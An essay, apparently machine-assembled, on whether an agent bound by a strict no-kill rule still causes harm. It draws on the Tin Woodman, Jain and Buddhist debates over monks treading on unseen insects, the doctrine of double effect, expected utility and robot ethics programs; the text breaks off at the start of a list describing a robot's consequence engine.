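# The insect on the path: how a machine that must never kill can still cause harm

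## What the problem is

A strict no-kill rule forbids an agent from killing any living being, no matter how much good the killing would do. The Tin Woodman, a character in L. Frank Baum's *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* (1900), tries to live by a similar rule. He is a woodcutter who lost his body part by part to an enchanted axe. A tinsmith replaced each part with metal, and the Woodman believes he lost his heart in the process.

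In chapter VI (*The Cowardly Lion* in the Standard Ebooks edition), the Tin Woodman is walking along a forest road with the girl Dorothy and her companions when he steps on a beetle and kills it. He has always taken care not to hurt any living creature, and he weeps as he walks on. His tears rust his jaw shut, and he cannot speak until the Scarecrow, another of the party, oils it. From then on he watches the road and steps over any ant he sees. His first reason is practical, since killing another beetle would make him cry and rust again. His second is moral. He thinks people with hearts have something to guide them, but "I have no heart, and so I must be very careful".

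Three chapters later, in *The Queen of the Field Mice* (Standard Ebooks), the Tin Woodman sees a wildcat chasing a field mouse and cuts off the wildcat's head with his axe. The strict rule would have forbidden this even to save the mouse, so he does not hold it. He also fells trees throughout the journey with no sign of regret, so by "living creature" he evidently means animals.

The beetle's death is the more instructive one, because he never chose to kill it. He is an embodied agent, meaning that he acts through a body and perceives through limited senses, as people and robots both do. Such an agent takes up room, presses on the ground and moves things it is not paying attention to. It can follow the rule against killing in every decision it makes and still cause deaths. This can happen in four ways, and a robot carrying a tray of seedlings across a garden path could encounter all of them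 in one crossing.

### Four ways to leave a death behind

The robot may fail to see the victim. For example, its wheel may run over a beetle the colour of the gravel because the camera is too high to pick the beetle out. The beetle is then an unobserved victim, meaning a being that an agent harms without perceiving it before or during the harm. After stepping on a beetle, the Woodman began to take due care, which is the looking, slowing and checking that one can reasonably ask of an agent before it acts.

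Due care reduces such deaths but will not end them. Dried branches and dead leaves covered the road the Tin Woodman walked that day, and he could not have seen an ant underneath however carefully he watched. How much care we can reasonably ask of an agent also depends on its senses. Two chapters before the beetle dies, in the Project Gutenberg text, Dorothy enters the forest as night falls and can see nothing, so she takes the arm of the Scarecrow, who sees as well as by day. An agent with poor eyesight can rely on someone who sees better or wait for morning, but it is not obvious which of these it owes to the beetles.

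Harm may also occur after the robot has moved on. Suppose a flat stone blocks the path, and the robot lifts it onto the lawn and continues. By noon the sun has dried out the ant larvae that lay under the stone. A side effect is any change an agent causes that is not part of its task, so the moved stone and the dead larvae are both side effects. The death of the larvae is also a secondary effect, which is a side effect caused by a later step in the causal chain rather than by the act itself. The crushed beetle was a side effect but not a secondary one, since the wheel killed it directly.

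An indirect killing can still be deliberate, though. In chapter VII two Kalidahs, beasts with the bodies of bears and the heads of tigers, chase the travellers over a felled tree that bridges a gulf. The Woodman chops away the end of the tree, and the Kalidahs die on the rocks below. His axe touched only wood, but he cut the tree to make them fall, so their deaths were his purpose rather than a side effect.

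How we judge the harm to the larvae depends largely on what the robot could have known. An outcome is foreseen if the agent predicted it, and foreseeable if the agent could have predicted it from the evidence it had or should have gathered. In chapter VIII, the travellers reach a field of poppies. People in that country know that the scent of so many poppies puts people to sleep, and that they never wake unless someone carries them away. Dorothy, a stranger there, walks in without foreseeing the danger. It was still foreseeable, because she could have learned of it by asking any local. A robot is in much the same position if its designers know that ants nest under stones but never told it.

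Moral theories disagree about how far this matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several claims that make up classic utilitarianism. One is that an act's rightness depends only on its actual consequences, not on those the agent foresaw, could have foreseen, intended or thought likely. If that claim is correct, the dead larvae count against moving the stone, however good the robot's evidence was. A defender of the claim can still decline to blame the robot, because whether an act was wrong is a separate question from whether the agent deserves blame.

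The robot can also hurt one animal while sparing another. For example, it may swerve to avoid a snail and run its outer wheel along a column of ants at the edge of the path. Poor sight may again be the cause, if the designers gave the robot a detector for snails but none for ants. But even a robot that detects every animal may have a snail ahead, ants on either side and a load too heavy to stop in time. Every movement open to it then kills something, and a rule that only forbids killing gives it no way to choose.

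The wildcat's death looks similar because one animal died and another lived, but the Woodman killed the cat as his means of saving the mouse. Supporters of the doctrine of double effect put great weight on this difference. *Consequentialism, moral responsibility, and the intention/foresight distinction* (Oakley, 1994) states the doctrine as holding that an agent may not intend a bad effect as a means to a good end, but may sometimes pursue the good end while merely foreseeing the bad effect. A strict rule never to kill plainly covers the axe blow, but its wording does not settle whether it also covers ants that the robot foresaw it would crush but did not aim to crush. The Woodman may have had a gentler option. Later in the same chapter he stops Dorothy's dog from chasing the mice by picking him up and holding him tight, though that might not have worked on a wildcat.

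The last way is to stand by while something else kills. The robot stops short of the snail, and a thrush takes it. Or a lawnmower is coming down the path, and the robot could park in front of it but doesn't. The difference between causing a harm and failing to prevent one is called the distinction between doing and allowing. On the same day that the Woodman steps on the beetle, the Lion offers to kill a deer for Dorothy's breakfast. The Woodman begs him not to, but does nothing more when the Lion goes off into the forest and finds his own supper, which he never describes to anyone.

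Read literally, a rule against killing permits this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains how much depends on whether the literal reading is morally sound. If doing harm is no worse than allowing it, nobody should object to active euthanasia where passive euthanasia is permissible, or to bombing civilians where that would reduce the total number of deaths in a war. There should also be an outcry when people in rich countries fail to prevent children elsewhere from dying of malnutrition and measles. Consequentialists hold that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, and almost all their opponents disagree. The consequentialist position would demand a lot of a garden robot, which would have reason to protect insects from the thrush and the mower as well as from its own wheels, and might take a long time to get to the seedlings. The opposite position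 could allow the robot to watch the mower approach an insect and do nothing.

It can also be hard to say whether a death counts as a killing. In Baum's chapter XII, a witch sends a swarm of bees to sting the travellers to death. The Woodman covers the others with the Scarecrow's straw, so the bees find only him. They break their stings on his tin and die in heaps around him, though he never strikes them.

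*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing* (Woollard, 2024) examines the main attempts to distinguish doing harm from allowing it, which lead to different verdicts on the Woodman and the bees. Warren Quinn's account depends on the difference between action and inaction. The Woodman stood still while the bees attacked, which suggests that he allowed their deaths. Shelly Kagan and Jonathan Bennett proposed counterfactual tests, which compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Without the Woodman, the bees would have found nobody to sting and survived, which suggests that he killed them. Woollard also discusses Philippa Foot's account, which looks at the sequence of events leading to the harm, and Jeff McMahan's treatment of cases where someone removes a barrier to harm. McMahan's cases are directly relevant to the lifted stone, which had been keeping the sun off the larvae. Any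 robot with a hot motor housing is in roughly the Woodman's position towards the insects that fly into it.

### Why insects make the case hard

A robot can look out for cows, but many insects are small enough to escape notice underfoot. They are also numerous. *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia in the ant* (Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes, 2026) puts the number of insect species at about 5.5 million, and Down To Earth's *370 billion crickets are farmed for food every year* gives some idea of the number of individuals. A robot that regularly goes outdoors will therefore probably kill some insects, and people disagree about whether those deaths matter morally.

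One reason to think insects matter is that they may be able to suffer. Vorjans and colleagues cut the foot from one leg of black garden ants under anaesthetic. Four days later, the injured ants sped up on a hot plate at 36 °C, whereas uninjured ants did so only at 38 °C. In vertebrates, such lasting oversensitivity is a recognised sign of pain sensitisation. Thomas White, an entomologist at the University of Sydney, and colleagues heated one antenna of house crickets. They reported in *Flexible Self-Protection as Evidence of Pain-Like States in House Crickets* (2026) that the crickets groomed that antenna more often and for longer than crickets whose antenna was only touched. Neither experiment proves that the insects felt pain, because an animal can detect damage and react to it without feeling anything. Vorjans and colleagues call their own results "far from conclusive", and *Honeybee Sentience*,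 a review of the evidence on bees, treats even prolonged grooming of wounds as a protective reflex.

Even so, expert opinion has shifted, at least among those who work on the question. Rowe's *The Era Beyond Eisemann et al. (1984)* recounts how people who denied that insects feel pain long relied on a 1984 paper by Craig Eisemann and co-authors. In Asterisk's *The Case for Insect Consciousness*, the philosopher Bob Fischer, who co-wrote a reassessment of that paper, calls the apparent evidence for insect pain "uncomfortably strong", though he worries that he has been too willing to give insects the benefit of the doubt.

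Moral standing need not depend on the capacity to feel pain. *Towards Bioethical and Functional Standards in the Slaughter Methods of Edible Insects*, a review of how insect farms kill their stock, cites the Jain principle of *ahimsa*, or non-violence toward all living beings, and Buddhist perspectives that encourage people to minimise harm even when they are unsure whether a creature can suffer. Someone who adopts a no-kill rule on these grounds can apply it to insects without further hot-plate experiments, but for someone who would protect only beings that can suffer, whether the rule covers beetles on the robot's path depends on those experiments.

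### Where the views part

Jain and Buddhist writers argued about monks who tread on insects, including a blind monk who could not have seen them. The same footstep may or may not break the rule against killing, depending on whether the breach lies in the death, an intention to kill, or a lack of care. A more recent approach is to judge agents by foreseeable outcomes, and engineers have built robots that predict the results of a movement before making it. Researchers in automated planning have tried the broader approach of having a machine limit all its side effects, including those nobody thought to list.

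Under any of these views, one must still decide how much risk of killing the rule allows, since hardly any step outdoors is free of it. Remote deaths are also disputed. *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh, 2025) cites an argument by Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill that doing good lacks the special moral significance of doing harm. If that is right, an act's unforeseeable benefits in the far future do not cancel its unforeseeable harms, even if the two are equally likely. The remaining disputes concern what machines can manage in practice. One is which victims their sensors can detect, which is a problem even for a vacuum cleaner designed to spare animals. The other is whether a robot makes itself safe by stopping, when there may be people nearby whom it cannot detect.

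## Whether an unseen death breaks the rule: the death, the intention or the care taken

Jain and Buddhist monks vow not to kill and traditionally travel on foot, so their teachers had to decide whether a monk broke his vow when an insect died under his feet. In the oldest Jain view, the death counted against him whether or not he saw the insect. Buddhists asked whether he meant to kill. Later Jain writers asked how carefully he had walked, and held a careless monk guilty of violence even if nothing died.

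### The early Jain view: no accidents

The Jain vow protects far more than insects. Johnson (2006), in *Are Jaina Ethics Really Universal?*, explains that Jain monks and nuns promise to spare both "mobile" beings, which have two or more senses and include people, birds and insects, and "static" beings, which have only touch. Static beings include plants and souls that each live in a single particle of earth, water, fire or air. Monks and nuns promise not to kill any of these beings, cause others to kill them or approve of the killing.

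According to Jain doctrine, harming a living being binds karma to the soul and so keeps the soul in the cycle of rebirth. In his earlier book *Harmless Souls* (1995), Johnson traces how this doctrine changed. He argues that the earliest Jain writers believed physical harm alone bound karma, whatever the monk intended. The Dasaveyaliya, an early text on ascetic conduct, forbids monks to injure any being "either consciously or unconsciously". The Suyagada, another early scripture, lists accidental sin and sin through an error of sight among thirteen kinds of activity, and Johnson notes that both bring bad karma. He concludes that no harm a Jain monk causes is an accident, because all harm comes from carelessness.

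The view that any death breaks the rule, even an unseen one, seems false at first, since a monk who watches every step can still crush an ant beneath a leaf. A defender can answer that the monk chose to walk over the leaves, knowing that he might crush things he could not see, when he could have stayed where he was. Johnson accordingly describes the early Jain monk's behaviour as above all inactive and restrained. The harm to the ant is also the same whether or not the monk noticed it, and the view gives nobody a reason to look away. If ignorance excused a death, a monk who watched the horizon would be safer from blame than one who watched the ground.

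This view came with practical rules. A monk must watch where he walks, put down his alms bowl carefully, and inspect his food and drink for living things. He checks his bedding and seat, and finds a clean place before disposing of anything, even phlegm. On his begging round he must take care not to stumble, because a fall would injure living beings however self-controlled he was. Jain monks and nuns also carry a soft broom or duster to clear insects from a spot before they use it, and they stop travelling during the rains, when the ground is thick with small creatures.

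Penances rose with the damage. In a scale that Johnson quotes, a monk who picks up or lays down a stick is innocent if he pays attention and cleans it. If he neglects either, he must do five days of austerity, provided no creature is harmed. If he harms a creature by spitting, or by accepting alms in a wet bowl, the penance is measured in months. If a creature dies, he loses all his seniority. Two monks who are equally careless with their sticks can therefore face very different penances, depending on whether an insect happened to be on the stick.

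Even some early texts soften the rule. The Ayaramga, which Johnson counts among the oldest Jain scriptures, discusses a virtuous monk who walks as prescribed but still kills living beings by touching them. His punishment comes within this life, whereas a monk who broke the walking rules must repent and do penance. Johnson reads this as a smaller consequence rather than an exemption. He suggests that such passages may have loosened an older, stricter rule, because a monk had little realistic chance of liberation under it.

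Lay Jains take a narrower vow than the full rule. It covers only the knowing or intentional destruction of mobile beings, so a householder who steps on an ant he did not see has not broken it. Anyone who wants to apply the Jain rule to a robot would have to say whether they mean the lay vow or the full one.

### The blind elder

The best-known Buddhist case comes from the traditional commentary on the *Dhammapada*, a collection of verses attributed to the Buddha. Ancient Buddhist Texts' *The Story about the Elder Cakkhupāla* gives it in full. Cakkhupāla, a householder who becomes a monk, settles in a village with sixty companions for the three months of the rains and resolves not to lie down during them. His eyes begin to stream. A physician sends him ointment and asks whether he lay down to apply it, but the elder will not break his resolution and does not answer. He goes blind at the same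 moment that he becomes an arahat, a person free of every mental defilement.

Later the elder is staying at Jetavana, the Buddha's monastery near Savatthi. A storm breaks one evening, and the rain stops during the night. Before dawn the elder, who is used to walking, goes out to pace and crushes a great many insects that have come out of the wet earth. The resident monks have not swept his walk in time.

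Some visiting monks find the dead insects in the morning and ask who has been walking there. They complain that Cakkhupala did no wrong while he could see, because he lay down and slept, but now that he is blind he has decided to take a walk and has killed all these creatures. They report him to the Buddha, who asks whether they saw him killing the insects. When they say they did not, the Buddha replies that Cakkhupala did not see the insects either, and that those who have destroyed the defilements have no thought of killing.

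The monks then ask why such a man went blind. The Buddha tells them that in a former life he was a physician who cured a woman's eyes. When she pretended to be worse to avoid paying him, he gave her a second ointment that blinded her. He therefore suffers in this life for one deliberate injury, but bears no guilt for many accidental deaths.

This reasoning is attractive because people have some control over what they intend and much less over what is under their feet. Johnson's article cites Richard Gombrich, a historian of Buddhism, who sees the Buddha's great innovation as locating the moral quality of an act in the intention behind it. On that view, a good act purifies the mind, and meditation purifies it directly. A death with no bad state of mind behind it leaves nothing to purify. Buddhists and Jains knew that they disagreed about this. In the Buddhist *Upali Sutta*, a Jain ascetic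 tells the Buddha that bodily deeds are the most blameworthy, and in a Chinese version of the discourse the Buddha answers that mental deeds weigh heaviest. Both texts are Buddhist reports of what the Jain said.

But the Buddha's answer does not fully address the visiting monks' complaint. They objected to Cakkhupala's decision to walk, and never claimed that he wanted to kill anything. He did not foresee the deaths, but he could have, since he knew that he was blind and presumably knew that it had rained. He could have asked one of the two novices who looked after him to check the ground, or waited for daylight.

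Jain writers mocked the Buddhist position. In a verse debate in the Suyagada, some Buddhists stop Ardraka, a prince who has become a Jain monk, and explain their view. In Bollee's translation, *Adda or the Oldest Extant Dispute Between Jains and Heretics* (1999), they claim that a person who roasts a lump of oil-cake on a spit, believing it to be a man, has soiled himself with killing. They say that a person who roasts a man, believing him to be oil-cake, has not, and that the roasted man would be a suitable meal for Buddhists to end a fast with. Jacobi's *Sutrakritanga (English translation)* (1895) has part of a granary in place of the oil-cake. Bollee prefers oil-cake, partly because a piece of a granary would be hard to put on a spit.

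Ardraka replies that nobody could mistake a man for such a thing and that only an unworthy person would claim otherwise. He also suspects that the Buddhists find it convenient to excuse ignorance because they would rather not know about the killing. They eat a fattened sheep that someone has killed and seasoned for a particular guest, and they say that the meal does not stain them.

Bollee remarks that the poem presents the Buddhist view in an exaggerated and ridiculous way. A Buddhist can accept the first half of the joke without embarrassment, since someone who tries to roast a man and roasts oil-cake by mistake has attempted murder. In the second half, only an honest mistake would excuse the act, and the example is absurd because no one could honestly make this one. Buddhist monastic law is also subtler than the parody. Harvey (1999), in *Vinaya Principles for Assigning Degrees of Culpability*,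 finds that it considers knowledge, perception, doubt and carelessness as well as intention. Cakkhupala spends much of his story urging other monks to be heedful.

But if carelessness is a fault of mind, a Buddhist can again ask whether Cakkhupala was careless to walk outside after the rain. The Buddha can dismiss the question because Cakkhupala is an arahat, whose mind has no faults left. An ordinary blind monk who took the same walk could not use that defence, and neither could the designers of a robot.

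### Careful or careless, whatever dies

The third view appears in the Pravacanasara, a treatise that Jains attribute to the teacher Kundakunda. Verse 3.17, in the version given in Jain's *Essence Of Jaina Scriptures*, begins "Let the creature die or live" and says that a careless monk has certainly done harm either way, while a monk who is careful in his observances incurs no bondage from harm alone. The next verse calls the careless monk a murderer of all six classes of living beings and compares the careful one to a lotus on water, which stays clean.

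Suppose two monks cross the same yard. The first watches the ground but crushes a beetle that runs under his foot as he steps. The second looks at the clouds and, by luck, crushes nothing. According to this verse, only the second has done violence. This improves on the death view because the monks' guilt doesn't depend on where the beetle ran, and on the intention view because the negligent monk is guilty even though he intended no harm.

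Pujyapada, another Jain commentator, quotes the same verse along with one about a monk who lifts his foot as the walking rule requires. In that second verse, if a small creature gets under the foot and dies, the monk incurs not even the slightest bondage. Johnson thinks Pujyapada and Kundakunda probably both took the shared verse from an older source, which makes it hard to say when the view arose.

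Amrtacandra, a commentator on the Pravacanasara, explains why care should matter so much. He distinguishes an internal breach, which is an impure state of attention, from the external breach of taking another being's life. Careless conduct never occurs without impure attention, so it proves that the impurity is there, while careful conduct proves that it is absent, even if something dies. The external breach matters only as an outward sign of the internal one.

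Johnson argues that this change was fundamental. Jain discipline rested on the belief that souls are everywhere and that harming them binds karma. If even one kind of harm does not bind, the logic of the system is "cracked and has to be reassembled". In the new version, the monk's inner state decides whether he has bound karma, much as it does for Buddhists, and his obedience to the monastic rules shows that state. Johnson thinks that in a world full of souls, the Jains could only put a practical limit on what counted as harm by making it depend on the monk's state of mind. A monk's daily behaviour hardly changed. He still watched the ground and cleaned his stick, but for a different reason.

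The break may have been less sharp than this suggests. The Dasaveyaliya already says that a monk who walks, stands, sits and lies down carefully does not bind evil karma, and the Ayaramga already treats a monk who walks correctly more leniently. The new claim seems to be that care alone settles the question, so that a careless monk can do violence even in an empty yard.

This view is a problem for anyone who wants a strict no-kill rule, because it replaces "never kill" with "never be careless". An agent can follow the second rule perfectly and still kill insects every day. Someone must also decide what counts as careful. For the monks, being careful meant following the monastic code to the letter, but a monk could do that on a path he knew was full of ants. Following the code therefore does not settle how much risk a careful agent may take, and these texts give no numerical limit.

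### When the agent sees the victim

So far the insects have been invisible. A monk might also see ants on the path and tread on them anyway, because someone is drowning on the other side. The doctrine of double effect, which Catholic moralists developed, deals with such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a man may kill an attacker if he intends only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. Joseph Mangan's formulation of 1949 has four conditions, and an act with a good and a bad effect must meet all of them:

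1. The act in itself is good or at least indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good effect.
4. There is a proportionately serious reason for permitting the bad effect.

Imagine a robot carrying medicine to a man who has collapsed at the end of a garden, with ants all over the path. Rolling along a path is harmless in itself. The robot's goal is to deliver the medicine, and crushing ants doesn't help it do that. Most people would accept that the man's life is a serious enough reason. If the robot is carrying seedlings instead, it still meets the first three conditions, but the fourth is doubtful.

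In the Suyagada, Ardraka also meets ascetics who kill one large elephant a year and live on its meat to spare other animals. They may kill fewer animals this way, but the third condition rules the policy out because the elephant's death is the means of saving the rest. Ardraka tells them that a man who kills even one animal a year brings about his own ruin, so the Jain and the Catholic moralist would agree on this case.

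They would disagree about the fourth condition, which requires weighing what an agent might gain by killing. A strict no-kill rule ignores that gain. The traditional Catholic version keeps its rule absolute by applying it only to intended deaths. Someone could read a robot's no-kill rule in the same way, but then the rule might allow the robot to drive over an ants' nest every morning if its errand were important enough.

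Defenders of double effect try to prevent such laxity. The Stanford entry points out that foreseeing a harm without intending it is never enough to justify it, since otherwise a doctor would be justified in treating kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. The agent must also look for less harmful alternatives. Michael Walzer argues that agents who cause harm as a side effect must accept extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce that harm. The robot might therefore have to take a longer route or cross more slowly.

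A harder objection is that the line between means and side effects is unclear. If a robot intends its wheel to press on a patch of gravel where a beetle is sitting, the crushing could be a separate effect or part of the pressing. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and the Stanford entry reports that no clear solution has emerged. Onlookers may not be reliable judges of it. Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional if they disapprove of it, so someone who loves beetles might be more likely than a gardener to call the crushing intentional.

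The doctrine has little to offer Cakkhupala. Mangan's conditions are for a person who foresees both effects, and the elder foresaw only his walk.

### Double effect as a program

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, turned the doctrine's conditions into logical formulas that a computer can check. Their program starts from Γ, a set of statements about what the agent knows of the world. It also has a function μ, which gives each state of affairs a value at each moment, positive if the state is good and negative if it is bad. An action at time *t* passes if it meets four requirements.

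The first is that no known obligation forbids it. The second concerns its net value, which the program adds up over every moment *y* from *t* + 1 to a time horizon *H*:

Σ over *y* [ Σ μ(*f*, *y*) for states *f* that the action starts − Σ μ(*f*, *y*) for states *f* that it ends ] > γ

γ is a positive threshold, so an action that does only slightly more good than harm fails. Third, the agent must intend at least one good effect and no bad ones. Finally, no bad effect may be a means to a good one. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also describe a condition that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all, but they left it out of the program because it requires difficult counterfactual reasoning.

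To decide whether one effect is a means to another, the program removes the things involved in the first effect from its description of the world and checks whether the second still happens. For example, if a thrown stone breaks a window, the window would stay whole without the stone, so throwing the stone was a means of breaking it.

They tried the program on two trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley is heading for two people. In one, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the agent can stop it by pushing one person in front of it. Each death had a value of −1 and γ was 0.5. The program allowed the switch and rejected the push, which failed only the test for means. Simulating each scenario took about a second. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia also tested a logic program on the trolley problem and double effect, using an explicit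 model of causation. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord object that such programs cannot represent beliefs and intentions properly.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their own definition of a means "far from perfect". One problem appears when the Tin Woodman kills a wildcat to save a mouse. If we remove the wildcat from the description, the mouse is still safe because nothing is chasing it, so the test counts the wildcat's death as a side effect, although it was plainly how the Woodman saved the mouse. The program could still reject the blow, but only if someone had entered that he intended the death.

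Unobserved victims pose a more basic difficulty, because the program reasons only from Γ. If the robot has not detected a beetle, Γ contains no beetle, no death follows from it, and the crossing passes the program's check. A robot with no camera would pass more often than one with a good camera, which creates the incentive to look away that the early Jain view removes. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their system cannot handle uncertainty, so it cannot represent the likelihood of beetles under the leaves. A longer horizon *H* would help with some delayed deaths, such as those of the ant larvae under the lifted stone, but only if Γ already includes the fact that sunlight dries them out.

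### Intention and care in a machine

Applying double effect to a machine also requires finding out what it intends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give the example of two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs. The cars behave identically, but only one complies with the doctrine. We also can't infer a system's intentions from what it values. Most people would value winning a million dollars, but few intend to win it, because they know they probably won't.

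The answer therefore depends on how the machine works. Some planning programs search for a series of actions that leads to a stated goal, and an inspector can read that goal. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say nobody can verify the intentions of a system that only turns sensor readings into movements. We could have it report its intentions in words, but we would have to trust that the report was honest.

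Care is easier to check, because an engineer can test whether a robot scans each patch of ground before its wheel gets there, slows down where leaves hide the gravel, and stays put when the light is too poor for its camera. Jain monks also had to judge each other by conduct since, as Johnson notes, a monk can demonstrate a pure attitude only through pure conduct. But for Amrtacandra, the conduct was evidence of the monk's state of attention. If a robot has no such state, its careful driving can't be evidence of one, and on his view it is unclear whether a careless robot does violence at all.

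The Suyagada's older position is that even a being without a mind, unaware of what its own body is doing, can perform an evil action. The Buddhist opponent in the text argues that it cannot. Few people would say that a lawnmower sins, but they can still accept the more modest point that a death may need an explanation and a remedy even when nobody involved had a guilty mind.

### Who sweeps the path

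Cakkhupala was blind and could not reliably clear his own walk. The resident monks could have cleared it for him, since they knew he was blind and could see the wet ground. The storyteller mentions their failure in a single sentence and the Buddha does not comment on it, so the story is weak evidence for any Buddhist teaching about their duty. It does show who had the relevant knowledge that night, and a robot's makers are often in the residents' position. They know how high the camera sits and what it misses, while the robot may have no information about either.

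Jain texts give firmer support for a duty on the makers. The ascetic vow covers causing others to kill, and the Dasaveyaliya extends this to injuries that a monk causes unconsciously. A maker held to that standard would be responsible for every beetle its robots ran over. The lay vow is less demanding because it covers only knowing destruction, but a company that has tested its robot on gravel and counted the dead beetles can no longer say it didn't know. Johnson's article describes a Jain industrialist who read the texts, talked to monks and came to believe that running his factories was wrong because they harmed living beings. He agonised over this but kept the factories. Johnson considers him unusual among lay Jains, most of whom have managed to think of themselves as good Jains while working in ordinary trades.

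The makers cannot take every precaution themselves, though. The owner knows whether it rained last night in a particular garden, and they do not. It seems reasonable to ask the makers for features that would help in every garden, such as a lower camera, a detector for ants as well as snails, and a warning about wet ground. The owner can then sweep the path or keep the robot indoors until the insects have gone. Sweeping may also injure a few insects, which is presumably why Jain brooms are soft. If the makers add a rain sensor that keeps the robot in its shed, they take over part of the owner's job and become responsible when the sensor fails.

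## Judging by foreseeable outcomes, and robots built to do so

A rain sensor keeps a garden robot in its shed based on the prediction that wet ground now means insects on the path later. Many philosophers think we should judge actions in a similar way, by the outcomes the agent could have foreseen. On this view, a death counts against the agent only if it was foreseeable.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a family's dinner to distinguish this view from similar ones. Bob feeds his children a hamburger without noticing that it is rotten. His wife Carol notices but doesn't want to buy more meat, so she serves it and hopes for the best. Their son Don, who doesn't know that rotten meat makes people ill, gives some to his little sister. None of them intends any harm. Only Carol acts wrongly if we judge by foreseen outcomes, but Bob does too if we judge by foreseeable ones, because he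 could easily have looked. Don doesn't act wrongly by either standard, although someone who knew more about food could have predicted the result. The entry also describes Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home. The bus crashes and the teenager dies, but Alice did wrong only if we judge by what actually happened.

### The doctor and the three drugs

The philosopher Frank Jackson gave the best-known argument against judging by actual outcomes in 1991. Feldman (2006) retells Jackson's example in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*. Dr Jill has a patient, John, with a nasty disease. Drug B is sure to cure him but has uncomfortable side effects. One of drugs A and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but Jill cannot tell which. Feldman adds his own values to the example, giving a complete cure +100, the cure with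 side effects +75, no treatment −50, and death −100.

To find an action's expected utility, we multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. If A and C are equally likely to be the cure, Jill's options come out like this:

- Drug A: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0
- Drug B: 1 × 75 = 75
- Drug C: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0
- No treatment: 1 × (−50) = −50

Most people would tell Jill to prescribe B. But suppose A happens to be the cure. If actual outcomes decide what is right, she ought to prescribe A, though she has no way of knowing this. She does know that B is not the best drug, so she would have to conclude that the only sensible prescription is certainly wrong. *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem* (Heydari Fard, 2018) quotes Jackson's explanation that a guide to action must in some sense be "present to the agent's mind".

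Defenders of judging acts by their actual outcomes reply by distinguishing the standard that makes an act right from the method an agent should use to choose. The Stanford entry compares this to golf, where the laws of physics govern the ball's flight but players don't calculate forces before a shot. Jill could therefore choose by expected utility, and if A turns out to have been the cure, her choice of B was wrong but blameless. This position is coherent, but it makes little difference to someone programming a robot, because they need the method.

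Feldman doubts that the method is any easier to use. American doctors can prescribe at least 24,000 drugs, alone or in combination, so a real Jill would have millions of options. Each option could turn out in thousands of ways, and she would need a value and a probability for every outcome. A robot with thirty possible movements can finish such a calculation, but only because somebody has already limited its options.

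Expected utility also conflicts with a strict no-kill rule. Suppose Jill learns that A is probably the cure, but has a probability *p* of killing John. A's expected utility is 100(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 100 − 200*p*, which is higher than B's 75 whenever *p* is below 0.125. By this calculation, she should accept almost a one in eight chance of killing John to spare him some side effects. Changing the value of death to −10,000 lowers the limit to about one in 400, but no finite value lowers it to zero. Someone who holds the strict rule can still judge by foreseeable outcomes, but must reject any action that involves a foreseeable killing, whatever its benefits.

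### The duty to look before acting

Anyone who judges by foreseeable outcomes also has a duty to gather evidence. Pongiglione (2021), in *Information, Ignorance, and Obligations to Know*, gives the example of a driver who, before reversing, should check that nobody is behind the car. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* describes John, who presses a button to start a treadmill without knowing that Mary is on it. He seems blameless, unless he is to blame for not knowing.

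Suppose a test would tell Jill for certain which drug is the cure, but the delay reduces the value of the outcome by 5. Testing and then prescribing the cure is worth 95, which is 20 more than prescribing B. If the test is wrong one time in ten, the total falls to 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 75, and she may as well prescribe B at once. Looking first is worthwhile only if it is accurate enough to make up for the delay and the result could change what the agent does. A robot that can steer therefore gains a lot from a quick scan of the gravel. A robot too heavily loaded to turn or stop once it is moving should scan before it sets off, because it can't act on anything it sees afterward.

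The duty to look is harder to explain if a rule depends on what the agent believes. Swenson (2016), in *Subjective Deontology and the Duty to Gather Information*, discusses such rules, including one that requires an agent to do what she believes will amount to refraining from killing. A robot that never checks the ground has no information about beetles, so it would seem to satisfy this rule wherever it drives. If it looks and finds a beetle, it then has a duty to steer round it.

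In Swenson's account, Holly Smith denies that we have a reason to take on a weightier duty just so that we can fulfil it. In her example, one friend asks Devon to feed a cat and another asks Devon to feed a goldfish. Either friend could find someone else. Breaking a promise to feed the cat would be worse than breaking a promise to feed the goldfish, but that gives Devon no reason to choose the cat. By the same reasoning, the robot would have no reason to go looking for beetles.

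Swenson replies that duties come with ideals, and that an agent does better by coming closer to one. An employer who can't afford a living wage acts permissibly by paying as much as she can. But if she is deciding which of two businesses to start, and only one could pay a living wage, she should start that one. This reply helps more with an agent who knows that she lacks information than with a robot whose software treats an unscanned path as empty, because according to that software the robot already meets the ideal. To criticise the robot, we have to appeal to the evidence it should have had.

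An agent can look and still believe something its evidence doesn't support. Zimmerman, in *Living with Uncertainty*, changes the example so that drug A is best for John, Jill believes B is best, and her evidence supports C. An adviser could say that she objectively ought to give A, subjectively B and prospectively C. Zimmerman points out that this would not help Jill, who can only act on one answer. A robot with a good camera and a bad image classifier is in a similar position, because its images may show a beetle that its software labels as gravel.

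### A robot that tries out its actions first

Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, built a robot that predicts the results of its actions before it moves. As he explains in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, a robot can estimate consequences by simulation, whereas it is much harder to see how to build one that follows duties or has virtues. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, call the simulator a consequence engine. It works as follows:

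1. A tracking system supplies the position and heading of the robot and of anyone nearby.
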